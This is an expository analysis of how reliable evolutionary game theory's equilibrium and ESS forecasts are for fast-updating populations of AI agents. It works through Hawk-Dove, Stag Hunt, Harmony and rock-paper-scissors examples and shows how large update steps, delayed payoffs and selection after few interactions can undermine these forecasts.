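# Reliability of equilibrium and ESS predictions for fast-updating populations of AI agents

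## What equilibrium and ESS predictions say about a population of AI agents

Evolutionary game theory studies how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when the payoff of each behaviour depends on what the rest of the population does. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain how animals of the same species fight, and it has since spread to economics and the theory of learning. Much of its appeal is that an analyst can write down the payoffs, find the states in which the population would stay put, and take one of them as the forecast, without following the population step by step. *Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable* (2021) credits this shortcut to a group of "folk theorems", which link these states to the equilibria of a game played once.

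Researchers now apply the same shortcut to AI agents, here meaning programs built on language models that act for users with little supervision. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everyone when demand is too high. Each assistant can use it heavily or hold back, and users copy the set-ups that earn more. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses a similar contest to find which strategies written for language-model agents would win in the long run.

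Equilibrium and ESS predictions describe how a population behaves in the long run, but AI agents change their behaviour after release, and developers replace them within months. It is unclear whether a game's equilibrium can still predict the behaviour of such a population. Willis and colleagues call their own analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it maps the states towards which imitation moves a population but does not estimate how long any real deployment would take to reach them.

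### A game of aggressive and restrained agents

In a simple game, two agents that know nothing about each other both want a resource worth 1. If both are restrained, they share it. An aggressive agent takes everything from a restrained one. Two aggressive agents fight until one wins the resource and the other loses 4, so with even odds each can expect (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. This is the Hawk-Dove game with different numbers. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) analysed it in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* for animals that either escalate a contest or only display. For software agents, the loss might be throttled access or a failed job.

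| Payoff to | against an aggressive agent | against a restrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| an aggressive agent | −1.5 | 1 |
| a restrained agent | 0 | 0.5 |

The population state is the share of deployed agents that follow each strategy at a given time. With only two strategies a single number x, the aggressive share, describes it completely. When agents meet at random, an aggressive one expects −1.5x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2.5x and a restrained one expects 0.5(1 − x). Aggression therefore has an advantage of

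(1 − 2.5x) − 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − 2x,

which is positive below x = 0.25, negative above it and zero at exactly 25%. There both kinds of agent earn 0.375.

That state is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies or a population state in which no single agent can gain by switching strategy. A Nash equilibrium need not give the population its highest average payoff. Here the average payoff is 0.5 − 2x² when a share x of the agents is aggressive, so agents in a population without aggression would earn 0.5 each, a third more than at the equilibrium. That population is not at a Nash equilibrium, because a single agent that became aggressive would double its payoff from 0.5 to 1.

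Real populations will hardly ever be exactly 25% aggressive, so the looser notion of an approximate equilibrium is more useful. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a stated small amount by switching. As long as both kinds of agent are present, the most any agent can gain here is 2|x − 0.25|. A population with 30% aggressive agents is therefore an approximate equilibrium to within 0.1, and one with 26% to within 0.02.

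The 25% could mean that a quarter of the agents are always aggressive and the rest never are, or that every agent is aggressive a quarter of the time. Maynard Smith and Parker drew the same distinction for animals, between a population of genetically different individuals and one of identical individuals with variable behaviour. Two agents picked at random will clash equally often in either case. But if the agents are fixed types, the 25% can change only when agents enter or leave the population, whereas agents that mix can each adjust their own probability of being aggressive.

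### Which resting points attract a population

A Nash equilibrium rules out profitable departures by one agent. It leaves open what happens after a few agents have departed anyway, and Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, proposed a stricter test for this. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a strategy, pure or mixed, that a small share of agents using any other strategy from the given set cannot invade. Write u(p, q) for the payoff of an agent that plays p against an opponent that plays q. Then p is an ESS if two conditions hold for every alternative q:

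- the equilibrium condition: u(p, p) ≥ u(q, p), so an invader does no better against the residents than they do against each other;
- the stability condition: if those two payoffs are equal, then u(p, q) > u(q, q), so the residents do better against invaders than the invaders do against their own kind.

An example in the 1973 article shows why the stability condition matters. When it fails, a population can stay in a state for a long time even though nothing keeps it there. Maynard Smith and Price simulated fights between five strategies and found that a population of "Hawks", which always fight dangerously, would not last, because against Hawks, Hawks averaged −19.5 and the timid "Mouse" averaged 19.5. They named "Retaliator", which fights dangerously only when provoked, as an ESS because nothing did better against it, though Mouse did equally well. Given that tie, the formal definition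 later in the article requires Retaliator to do strictly better against Mouse than Mouse does, but their table gives 29.0 for both. Nothing drives Mouse out, so its share can drift upwards, and they calculate that once it exceeds 7%, a strategy that probes for weak opponents replaces Retaliator as the main type.

The 25% mixture in the running example does have such a force. Every strategy earns 0.375 against it, so the equilibrium condition holds with equality and whether the mixture is an ESS depends on the stability condition. That condition requires a resident to earn more against an invader than a fellow invader does. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* derives this margin for any Hawk-Dove game. With a prize of 1, a cost of 4 and an invader that is aggressive with probability w, the margin is 2(0.25 − w)², which is positive for every w other than 0.25. For example, against an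 invader that is aggressive half the time, a resident earns 0.125 and a fellow invader earns nothing.

This result assumes that the agents are anonymous. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that if contestants can see a difference in role, such as who arrived first, the mixture is no longer an ESS. A convention replaces it, in which the first to arrive takes the resource and the latecomer yields, or the reverse. Software agents could plausibly use timestamps to tell who arrived first.

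Neither definition contains any time. An ESS is a static concept, as *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) stresses, and to explain how a population reaches it one has to add a rule of change. The usual choice is the replicator dynamics, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, derives it from a simple picture. In a short interval ε, a fraction ε of the population plays the game and leaves copies in proportion to its payoffs, while everyone else carries on as before. Letting ε shrink towards zero gives a smooth equation, which for two strategies reads

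dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff advantage of the first strategy).

With the payoffs above, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.5 − 2x). Letting ε shrink assumes slow change, because only a small fraction of the population then revises its behaviour at any moment. If a large fraction switches at once, the population can overshoot the equilibrium, and a state that attracts it under slow updating may no longer do so.

With this equation in hand, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, can state how equilibrium and movement relate:

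- Every Nash equilibrium is a resting point of the replicator dynamics.
- Every stable resting point is a Nash equilibrium, and so is every point that a population converges to from a start with all strategies present.
- A strict Nash equilibrium, in which every departure costs the agent something, attracts all nearby states.
- An ESS attracts all nearby states too, and if it uses all the available strategies it attracts every state in which all of them are present.

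The converses do not hold, and the failure that matters for forecasting is that a Nash equilibrium need not attract the population. Miękisz gives the example of hunters who each get 5 if they hunt a stag together, 3 if they hunt a hare, and nothing if they hunt a stag alone. A population with 60% stag hunters is at a Nash equilibrium, since both choices earn 3 on average. At 61%, stag hunting earns more and spreads to everybody, and at 59% it dies out. A forecaster who predicted that the population would stay at this equilibrium would almost certainly be wrong. An ESS is a much safer prediction, but the ESS test can reject states that do attract the population. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a three-strategy game with a resting point where all three strategies are present, which continues to attract the population over a range of payoffs for which it is no longer an ESS.

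So under slow, continuous updating the 25% forecast is about as good as such forecasts get. The population moves towards it from any start that includes both kinds of agent. It also does so at a definite speed. Close to the equilibrium, write x = 0.25 + d with d small. The equation then reduces to

dd/dt ≈ −2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × d = −0.375d,

so a small deviation decays at a rate of 0.375 per unit of time. (That this equals the equilibrium payoff is no accident. In a Hawk-Dove game with prize V and cost C, both come to (V/2)(1 − V/C).) The relaxation time, in which a small deviation from a stable equilibrium shrinks to about 37% of its size, is 1/0.375, or about 2.7 units. A deviation of four percentage points is down to one and a half by then.

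This figure can be misleading far from the equilibrium, because agents have few others to copy a rare strategy from. If 1% of agents are aggressive at the start, only about 3% are after 2.7 time units, and reaching 20% takes about 10.

### What reproduces, and how fast

Everything so far assumes that successful strategies multiply. Animals do this by having offspring, and AI agents need some equivalent. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the trained model, frozen at deployment, as the organism. The model reproduces when developers fine-tune it, distil it (train a new model to imitate it) into a successor or build the next generation from it, and its line ends when they abandon it. Users also affect which models spread, since a model that nobody adopts has almost no share of the population. The natural unit is therefore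 a version, meaning a released model with its default instructions, which competes with other versions for use.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a small population of AI agents whose behaviour could change only when agents were replaced. All twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. In the two market conditions, agents earned money for solving arithmetic problems, and those that went bankrupt were replaced by agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. Although no agent had a memory or received feedback, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds in a market that charged for output length, with about fifty replacements per run. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast their design with a bidding arena by Ying and colleagues,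 in which agents rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on their results, so individual agents change as well as the population's behaviour.

An actual deployment is likely to involve both processes, on top of the game itself, and that makes three speeds to keep track of.

*Interaction* is how often agents meet and collect payoffs. Willis and colleagues consider assistants that make decisions too fast and too often for users to approve each one.

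*Within-deployment learning* is a change in an agent's behaviour after release that comes from context, memory, copied tactics or further training. For example, an agent that stores a note about a failed request can behave differently the next day.

*Version selection* is the change in each version's share of the population as users and developers adopt, copy and retire versions. It might take weeks or months, depending on how readily users switch and how often developers release new versions.

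The replicator equation has a single timescale, so using it requires assumptions about the speed of interaction, of learning within a deployment, and of environmental change. Interaction has to be fast enough for each strategy's realised payoff to match its expected payoff before the strategies' shares change. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* describes the idealisation behind this, for both the ESS and the replicator dynamics, as an infinite population from which new groups of players are repeatedly drawn at random. If the shares in the equation are shares of versions, learning within a deployment also has to be negligible, because a version that was restrained at release must still be restrained when it receives its payoff. The environment must also stay constant throughout. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*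 makes this assumption explicit by defining its population of models only over a period in which deployment conditions stay roughly constant. These approximations are often tolerable for animals, but much less obviously so for products with a working life of months.

Ecologists faced a similar problem. Sanchez and Gore (2013) recount in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* that most models of population size left evolution out because modelers assumed it was too slow to matter. Field studies then found gene frequencies changing about as fast as population sizes. In *How fast is fast?*, DeLong, Forbes and colleagues (2016) compared the two rates across a wide range of species and found that traits changed on average at about a quarter of the rate of population size, and generally at no more than two thirds of it. That is still too fast to treat traits as constant. Ecologists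 responded by modeling both processes together, including the feedback between them.

In the running example, the reliability of the equilibrium prediction depends on how long a unit of time is. If a unit is a month of version selection, a small disturbance fades with a relaxation time of 2.7 months, and a new aggressive version that starts with 1% of the population needs most of a year to get near its equilibrium share. If developers then release a serious competitor every four months, the population will spend much of its time moving toward an equilibrium, and the new strategies may change which equilibrium that is. If a unit is a day, the same releases hardly disturb the forecast. The payoffs are identical in the two cases, so we cannot distinguish them by examining the game alone.

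### The final state, the average and the worst moment

People also want different things from a forecast. A designer planning a service's capacity for steady use may care about the final state, an operator who pays for every clash cares about the average over time, and someone responsible for safety may care most about the worst moment before the population reaches its final state. Analysts often use the equilibrium to predict all three.

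Suppose a population starts with 60% aggressive agents, perhaps because a popular release shipped with pushy default instructions. Under the replicator equation, the aggressive share falls to 40% after 1.7 units of time, 30% after 4.2 and 26% after 8.2, so 25% is a correct forecast of the final state.

The average over the first ten units is higher, about 32%, and can be calculated without a simulation. Dividing the replicator equation by x(1 − x) shows that the log odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), change at the rate 0.5 − 2x. The average share over a period of length T is therefore 25% plus the total fall in the log odds divided by 2T. The log odds fall by about 1.48 over the ten units, which adds about seven percentage points. Over a hundred units the excess would be under one point, but perhaps no version lasts that long.

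The average payoff is lowest at the start, when 60% aggression makes it 0.5 − 2 × 0.36 = −0.22. The typical agent would then do better by staying away, whereas at equilibrium it earns 0.375. The initial loss can't be calculated from the equilibrium alone because it depends on where the population began.

In other games, the equilibrium correctly predicts the population's average over time but not its final state. Hofbauer and Sigmund prove that if the replicator dynamics keeps every strategy's share above some fixed positive level, the time-averaged shares converge to the game's one interior equilibrium, even if the population never settles there. Given enough time, an operator whose losses add up with each clash could rely on the equilibrium in such a game, but someone who has to plan for the worst moment could not, because populations with the same long-run average can swing by very different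 amounts.

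## What large, late or noisy updates do to a stable equilibrium

The 25% forecast depends on agents revising their behaviour gradually, responding to current payoffs and judging a strategy by its average result over many encounters. AI agents can violate each of these conditions even if the game doesn't change. In most of the cases below, the 25% state is still a Nash equilibrium and an ESS, but the population doesn't settle there.

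### Large steps

Suppose that all agents revise together at fixed intervals. A common rule for this in machine learning is exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge. It multiplies each strategy's share by e raised to the power of the step size times the strategy's payoff, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. With η for the step size and u_A and u_R for the payoffs of aggression and restraint, the new aggressive share is

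x′ = x e^(η u_A) / [x e^(η u_A) + (1 − x) e^(η u_R)].

The rule is easier to read in log odds. With the payoffs of the running example,

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) + η(0.5 − 2x).

In the replicator equation, the rate 0.5 − 2x changes continuously with x, whereas an update with step size η applies the current rate for η units of time without recomputing the payoffs.

To find the limit, write x = 0.25 + d with d small. The log odds then change by −2ηd, and a small change in log odds moves the share by x(1 − x) = 0.1875 times as much. After one update the deviation is

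d′ ≈ (1 − 0.375η)d.

A small deviation from equilibrium shrinks with each update if 1 − 0.375η is between −1 and 1, so the step size η must be below 2/0.375, or about 5.3. The relaxation time is 1/0.375, so this limit is two relaxation times per update. If 30% of agents are aggressive and the equilibrium is 25%, one update with a step size of 1 lowers the share to 27.9%. A step size of 2.67 lowers it to 24.7%, close to the equilibrium, and a step size of 5.33 lowers it to 20.1%, about as far below the equilibrium as it started above.

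Beyond the limit, each update overshoots the equilibrium by more than it corrects. At a step size of 6.86, the population ends up alternating between 5% and 45% aggressive agents. When 5% are aggressive, aggression earns 0.4 more than restraint, so the log odds rise by 6.86 × 0.4 = 2.74, from −2.94 to −0.20, which corresponds to 45%. At 45%, aggression earns 0.4 less than restraint, so the next update lowers the log odds by 2.74 and returns the population to 5%. This cycle is stable, because a small deviation from it shrinks by about a sixth over every two updates. A population that starts at 30% goes to 18%, 37%, 10%, 46% and 4%, and then gradually approaches the cycle. The two shares average 25%, but the population is never near 25%. In both states, an agent on the less profitable strategy could gain 0.4 by switching, which is more than any agent earns at the equilibrium.

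A step size of 6.86 is a strong response, since a payoff gap of 0.4 then multiplies the odds of the better strategy by more than fifteen in one update. Human users who switch assistants one at a time are unlikely to respond this strongly. Such a response is easier to imagine among agents that share a memory, or when a vendor changes the default instructions of a whole fleet overnight. The limit on the step size depends on how many agents revise together. If only a fifth of them apply the rule at each update, the deviation becomes (1 − 0.2 × 0.375η)d and the limit rises fivefold, to about 27. Multiplying every payoff by ten divides the limit by ten.

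Other update rules lead to the same replicator equation when steps are small, but they don't necessarily have the same limit. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three of these rules in two-strategy games where each strategy does best when it is rare, as in the running example.

| Update rule | What happens in one update | Large steps in general | Large steps in the running example |
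|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Each type multiplies by one plus the step size times its payoff | Always converges | Converges |
| Pairwise imitation | Agents look at a random other agent and copy a better strategy with a probability proportional to the payoff gap | Converges, cycles or becomes chaotic, depending on the equilibrium share | Converges at every step size the rule allows |
| Exponential weights | Each share grows exponentially with its payoff | Loses stability, and almost always becomes chaotic | Loses stability above 5.3 |

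Reproduction is safe even with large steps. The new aggressive share is x(1 + ηu_A) divided by 1 + η times the average payoff, so a larger step raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction. However large the step, the share moves no further than the fraction of the total payoff that aggressive agents earned in the previous population. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos use a version of the game in which agents that meet their own kind earn nothing, and in that version an infinitely large step would land exactly on the equilibrium. The rule requires payoffs that are never negative, so in the running example a constant must be added to every payoff.

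Imitation has the same local stability limit as exponential weights, a step size of 5.3 in the running example, but its step size can't go that high. Above about 3.6, the formula would have more agents giving up aggression than there are aggressive agents. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that imitation's valid step sizes always end before the stability limit when the equilibrium share is below a third or above two thirds. Between those values imitation can lose stability, and between roughly 44% and 56% it can become chaotic. Near the middle of the range, imitation may even be the more erratic rule. In their numerical example with a 45% equilibrium, both rules lose stability at the same step size, but cycles of length three, which imply chaos, appear at about 12.5 under imitation and about 55 under exponential weights.

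Chaos here means Li–Yorke chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting states from which any two paths come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos sketch a proof for exponential weights by finding a state that rises in one update and is below its original value after three. The running example meets this condition at a step size of 10, where the share of aggressive agents rises from 5% to 74%, falls to 0.015% and then recovers to only 2.2%.

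Starting from 5%, this population eventually settles into a cycle of six states that repeats indefinitely, with peaks at 74% and 68%. Chaotic paths exist, but this start does not lead to one. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, also report that chaotic and stable periodic behaviour coexist under exponential weights in a two-strategy congestion game. A proof of chaos therefore rules out a guarantee of convergence, but is weaker evidence of what a typical population will do. Large swings can also eliminate a strategy from a small population. Among a thousand agents, 0.015% is less than one agent, so aggression would probably disappear during the first collapse and the formula would no longer apply.

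Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, found chaos with two strategies by enlarging the payoffs and leaving the step size at 1. This is impossible in continuous time, because a single share moving smoothly along a line cannot oscillate or behave chaotically. Vilone and colleagues gave two cooperators a payoff of 1 each and two defectors 0, and varied the payoff T of a defector against a cooperator and the payoff S of a cooperator against a defector. Most studies keep T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1. Within those ranges they found only convergence to fixed points, as in continuous time, but at larger payoffs they found cycles and chaos.

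Their equation is the imitation rule in the table, so this result is not independent of the work by Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, but it helps to show how far an ordinary game is from instability. If T and S are equal, a calculation like the one above shows that the mixed equilibrium loses stability once both exceed about 4.6. The running example, rescaled to fit their scheme, has T = 1.25 and S = 0.75, well inside the square. Some of the chaos that Vilone and colleagues describe also involves shares below zero or above one. They argue that this chaos still matters because it makes the population's final strategy impossible to predict. That seems a weaker result, since the formula no longer describes a population when shares leave that range.

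Step-size limits also apply when individual learners play each other. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) gives an example of two learners that start from exactly opposed positions and oscillate if the step is too large. Changing the learning rule can help, but the step size must still be limited. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) studies a variant in which each learner uses recent payoffs to anticipate the next ones. In the two-player games it covers, stability depends on the product of the two step sizes, so a small step by one learner can offset a large step by the other.

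Convergence guarantees are somewhat better for equilibria in which everyone uses the same single strategy. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) gives a way to certify a set of starting states from which exponential weights reaches the equilibrium if the step is small enough. As the number of available actions grows, the certified set covers a rapidly shrinking share of the states that do converge. The result also assumes that agents observe their payoffs exactly and use the current state's payoffs at each update.

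### Old payoffs

A population can take tiny steps and still miss its equilibrium if it acts on old information. Suppose the replicator equation holds, except that agents respond to the payoff difference of τ time units ago. Near the equilibrium, the deviation then obeys

dd/dt ≈ −0.375 d(t − τ).

The longest delay that the equilibrium can tolerate is the one at which an oscillation neither grows nor fades. Try d = cos(ωt). Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), so the equation requires ω sin(ωt) = 0.375 cos(ωt − ωτ). That is true at all times if ω = 0.375 and ωτ = π/2, because a cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine. The limit is therefore

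0.375τ = π/2, or τ ≈ 4.2 time units.

At this delay, the population is still responding to the peak of a swing when it passes through 25%, so it is changing fastest at that point. Each full oscillation lasts four times the delay, or about 17 time units. Small oscillations grow if the delay is longer and die out if it is shorter. If the delay is below about one time unit, the population returns to 25% without overshooting.

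If a time unit is a month of version selection, the forecast of a steady 25% fails when users choose based on results more than about four months old. This assumes that all users rely on information of the same age. The resulting oscillation also takes many months to become visible, and the versions may not last that long.

Delays and large steps make each other worse. If agents use exponential weights but respond to the payoffs from one update earlier, the deviation follows d(n + 1) = d(n) − 0.375η d(n − 1), which is stable only if η is below 1/0.375, or about 2.7. A one-update delay therefore halves the largest stable step size, and a two-update delay lowers it to about 1.6. A population may be stable when its agents only react strongly or only rely on last week's logs, but unstable when they do both.

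Alboszta and Miękisz (2004), in *Stability of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Discrete Replicator Dynamics with Time Delay*, showed that the effect of a delay depends on what is delayed. They credit the limit above to Tao and Wang, who derived it in 1997 for any two-strategy game with a stable mixture. They compare two models of such games, both of which have a small fraction ε of the population play in each short interval. Let p be the number of agents with a given strategy and U their average payoff.

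- With delayed imitation, p(t + ε) = (1 − ε)p(t) + ε p(t) U(t − τ). The agents who have the strategy now gain followers according to what it earned τ units ago.
- With delayed reproduction, p(t + ε) = (1 − ε)p(t) + ε p(t − τ) U(t − τ). The agents who had the strategy τ units ago left offspring according to what they earned, and those offspring become active now.

The formulas differ in only one term, but Alboszta and Miękisz prove that a long enough delay in imitation makes the mixed ESS unstable, while no delay in reproduction does. This is because the mix of offspring depends on both the payoffs and the population at the time their parents reproduced. Suppose 45% of agents in the running example are aggressive, and add 1.5 to every payoff so that none is negative. Then 39% of their offspring will be aggressive. That is closer to the 25% equilibrium than 45% is, and on the same side of it,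 so however late the offspring arrive, they can't push the population further from equilibrium than it has already been.

Under imitation, users compare old payoffs but copy agents from the current population. Aggression may have earned its good score when 5% of agents were aggressive. If 35% are aggressive by the time users read that score, the score still makes them more likely to switch to aggression, and they now have many more aggressive agents to copy.

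Users who choose an agent from old evaluations are therefore closer to delayed imitation. They choose among current versions, and today's market shares determine which ones they come across, so only the scores are old. A developer fits delayed reproduction better if they collect transcripts from deployed agents, keep more from the agents that did well, and release a model trained on them months later. The mix of behaviours in the training data then comes from the same period as the results. That pipeline would keep its stabilising effect only if the developer sampled agents roughly in proportion to their use. A developer who found the tactic that scored best last spring and trained every new agent to use it would be imitating again, with a large step as well as a delay.

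The delays discussed so far are equal for both strategies and don't move the equilibrium. Miękisz and Bodnar (2021), in *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays*, gave the strategies different delays in the reproduction model and found that the equilibrium moves. Their main example is a Snowdrift game, which has the same structure as the running example, with cooperators in place of restrained agents. Without delays, 75% of the population cooperates. If defectors take twice as long to reproduce as cooperators, that share rises as both delays grow, until defection disappears. If cooperators take twice as long, it falls towards about 37%.

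Even short delays can shift a stable equilibrium or eliminate one of its strategies. Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Vardanyan (2023), in *Small time delay approximation in replicator dynamics*, derived an approximate formula for the equilibrium under small delays. In their Snowdrift example, half the population cooperates without delays. If only defectors reproduce with a delay, they die out when that delay exceeds one ninth of a time unit.

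That number looks alarming, but it depends on rapid growth. In these models, the strategies coexist when their payoffs are equal after discounting for the growth that each one misses while it waits. If the population grows at rate λ, the condition is

U_C e^(−λτ_C) = U_D e^(−λτ_D),

where C and D stand for cooperation and defection. When λ is zero, the delays drop out and the original equilibrium returns. In the example of Miękisz and colleagues, the population near its undelayed equilibrium grows at a rate of about 2, so it doubles roughly every third of a time unit. For AI agents, the mechanism would matter in a market that is expanding quickly, if one kind of agent took longer to deploy than another, for instance because cautious customers test it first. In a mature market, the same difference in delays would have little effect on the equilibrium.

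### Few interactions before selection

The analysis so far has assumed that every agent earns the expected payoff of its strategy. If selection acts after only a few encounters, luck does not average out. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006), in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, found that rapid selection can then favour a different strategy, not just add noise around the same equilibrium.

Their model has a population of 100 agents. In each round, s randomly chosen pairs play the game one after another. The model then picks one agent to reproduce, with probability proportional to its payoff from that round, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. Payoffs reset to zero before the next round. With large s, the model reproduces the standard theory. With s = 1, the payoffs from a single pairing determine which agent reproduces. An agent then survives for 100 rounds on average and plays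 about two games, but only payoffs from the current round affect reproduction.

The clearest case is the Harmony game, in which there is no conflict of interest at all:

| Payoff to | against strategy 1 | against strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| strategy 2 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Strategy 1 earns more whatever the opponent does. When s is large, strategy 1 takes over from almost any starting point, as the equilibrium analysis predicts. When s is small, the inefficient strategy 2 takes over unless nearly everyone starts with strategy 1.

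With one pairing per round, if both players use strategy 1, one of them reproduces, so strategy 1 gains a copy regardless of how well they did. Strategy 2 also gains a copy when both players use it, even though they earn almost nothing from each other. Payoffs affect the result only when the two strategies meet, and then strategy 2 earns 0.75 and strategy 1 earns 0.25. In a population split evenly between them, strategy 1 earns 0.625 on average and strategy 2 earns 0.38, but strategy 1 supplies only 37.5% of the new copies, compared with about 62% when s is large.

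In the later review *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) derive a formula for the chance of fixation, when one strategy takes over a finite population, for s = 1. According to that formula, strategy 1 has less than a 2% chance of taking over even if 90 agents start with it and only 10 start with strategy 2.

For the Stag Hunt, Roca and colleagues used payoffs of 1 for a stag hunter against another stag hunter, 0.01 for a stag hunter against a hare hunter, 0.8 for a hare hunter against a stag hunter, and 0.2 for a hare hunter against another hare hunter. In the standard theory, the boundary between the two outcomes is at 49% stag hunters. As s falls, the boundary moves up, so stag hunting needs a larger initial share to win. With s = 1, hare hunting wins from almost any starting mix.

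The Snowdrift game is the most relevant to the running example, because the standard theory predicts a lasting mixture. With the payoffs that Roca and colleagues chose, 19% of the population should cooperate. In a finite population without new variants, chance eventually leaves only one strategy (fixation), so they measured how long the population spent in each state before that. With 100 pairings per round, cooperation stayed close to 19% for a long time, wherever it had started. With 10, the mixture persisted at a lower level of cooperation. With 5, no mixture persisted, and the population drifted to universal defection. According to the 2009 review, the time to fixation grows in proportion to population size when s = 1, but exponentially with it when s is large.

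The running example behaves the same way. With 1.5 added to each payoff, an aggressive agent gets 2.5 when it meets a restrained one, which gets 1.5. If a single pairing decides who reproduces, the aggressive agent reproduces in 62.5% of mixed encounters. Costly fights between aggressive agents don't slow the spread of aggression, because whichever agent reproduces is aggressive. The aggressive share therefore tends to rise whatever its current level, and the likely result is a population of only aggressive agents, each losing 1.5 per encounter in the original payoffs. The equilibrium forecast of 25% would dangerously underestimate aggression.

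The number of interactions needed before selection acts depends on the game. Roca and colleagues found in the review that it hardly depends on population size, so not every agent has to play first. In the Harmony game, the outcome switches at two or three pairings per round in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. In the Stag Hunt, the standard prediction returns at about 100 pairings per round.

One objection is that these results come from a tiny effective population, since with small s only the few agents that have just played can reproduce. Roca and colleagues tested this by giving every agent some background fitness, a chance to reproduce that does not depend on the game. In the Stag Hunt, a background worth a tenth of the total game payoff changed almost nothing. When the background was worth as much as the game payoff, the boundary moved less, though still noticeably. When it was worth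 ten times as much or more, reproduction became practically random for every value of s.

The effect isn't just an artefact of a few agents doing all the reproducing, but it weakens as other influences on success grow. For AI agents, those influences include price, speed and brand, which may well matter more than how an agent does in any one contest. When this background fitness is very strong, the equilibrium forecast is still unreliable, because the game no longer affects which strategy spreads and the population drifts.

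Rapid selection can also favour the more efficient strategy. The 2009 review describes an older disagreement in economics about games like the Stag Hunt, in which one equilibrium has higher payoffs and the other is less risky. In the model by Kandori and colleagues, every player met every other before strategies changed, and the less risky equilibrium won in the long run. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, each player met only one opponent before strategies changed, and the equilibrium with higher payoffs won. Miękisz later showed that this second result depends on the population size and on how often players make mistakes. Rapid selection hurt the efficient strategy in the model by Roca and colleagues because players there use a different rule for changing strategy after a few results.

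A forecast should therefore account for how users and developers sample an agent's performance. A user who adopts whichever agent scored higher in a single contest is close to the case s = 1, and will favour agents that beat the other kind, however badly they do against copies of themselves. A developer who compares average results over thousands of varied encounters is close to the standard theory, provided that the test population contains the strategies in the proportions the agents will actually meet. Testing agents only against last year's population would remove the noise but reintroduce the delay, because developers would be choosing agents based on out-of-date proportions.

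## Games in which populations cycle even when updates are slow

When only two strategies compete and updates are slow, the population cannot cycle because its state is a single number, the share using one of the strategies. A third strategy makes cycles possible. These cycles come from the payoffs, so slower updating makes them take longer but does not remove them.

### Three types of agent that beat each other in a circle

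Suppose agents trade on a marketplace. Trusting agents believe what others tell them, exploiting agents lie to anyone who will believe them, and checking agents verify everything. Exploiting agents beat trusting ones but lose to checking ones. Checking agents lose to trusting ones, which close deals while the checkers are still verifying. For simplicity, assume every win adds W to an agent's payoff and every loss subtracts L.

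| Payoff to | against trusting | against exploiting | against checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusting | 0 | −L | W |
| exploiting | W | 0 | −L |
| checking | −L | W | 0 |

This game is rock-paper-scissors. For any positive W and L, its only Nash equilibrium is a population with a third of each type, but whether the population converges to that mix depends on whether W or L is larger.

Call the three shares x, y and z. Their product xyz is a convenient measure of closeness to the equilibrium, because it is largest when the shares are equal and zero when a type is missing. Under the replicator dynamics, the logarithm of each share changes at a rate equal to that type's payoff minus the population average. The three payoffs add up to W − L, and the average payoff is (W − L)(xy + yz + zx). Adding the three rates therefore gives

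rate of change of ln(xyz) = (W − L)[1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)].

The square bracket is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If wins outweigh losses, the product rises and the population spirals inward. If they are equal, the product stays constant and the population orbits the equilibrium. If losses outweigh wins, the product falls and the population spirals outward. Close to the equilibrium, a deviation grows at the rate (L − W)/6, or shrinks if this is negative, and the population completes a loop every 21.8/(W + L) units of time.

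| Payoffs | Path | Length of a small loop | Deviation after one loop | Equilibrium is an ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 2, L = 1 | inward | 7.3 | 30% of its original size | yes |
| W = 1, L = 1 | orbit | 10.9 | unchanged | no |
| W = 1, L = 2 | outward | 7.3 | 3.4 times its original size | no |

A forecaster who looks only for Nash equilibria gets the same answer in all three rows. The ESS test does better because only the inward case passes it. A resident outdoes an invader by (W − L)/2 times the sum of the invader's squared deviations from one third, and this margin is positive only in the inward case.

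In the middle case, a population that starts with 50% of one type and 25% of each of the others keeps cycling, with each type's share moving between 19% and 50%. Each share still averages one third over the long run, by the averaging result of Hofbauer and Sigmund described earlier.

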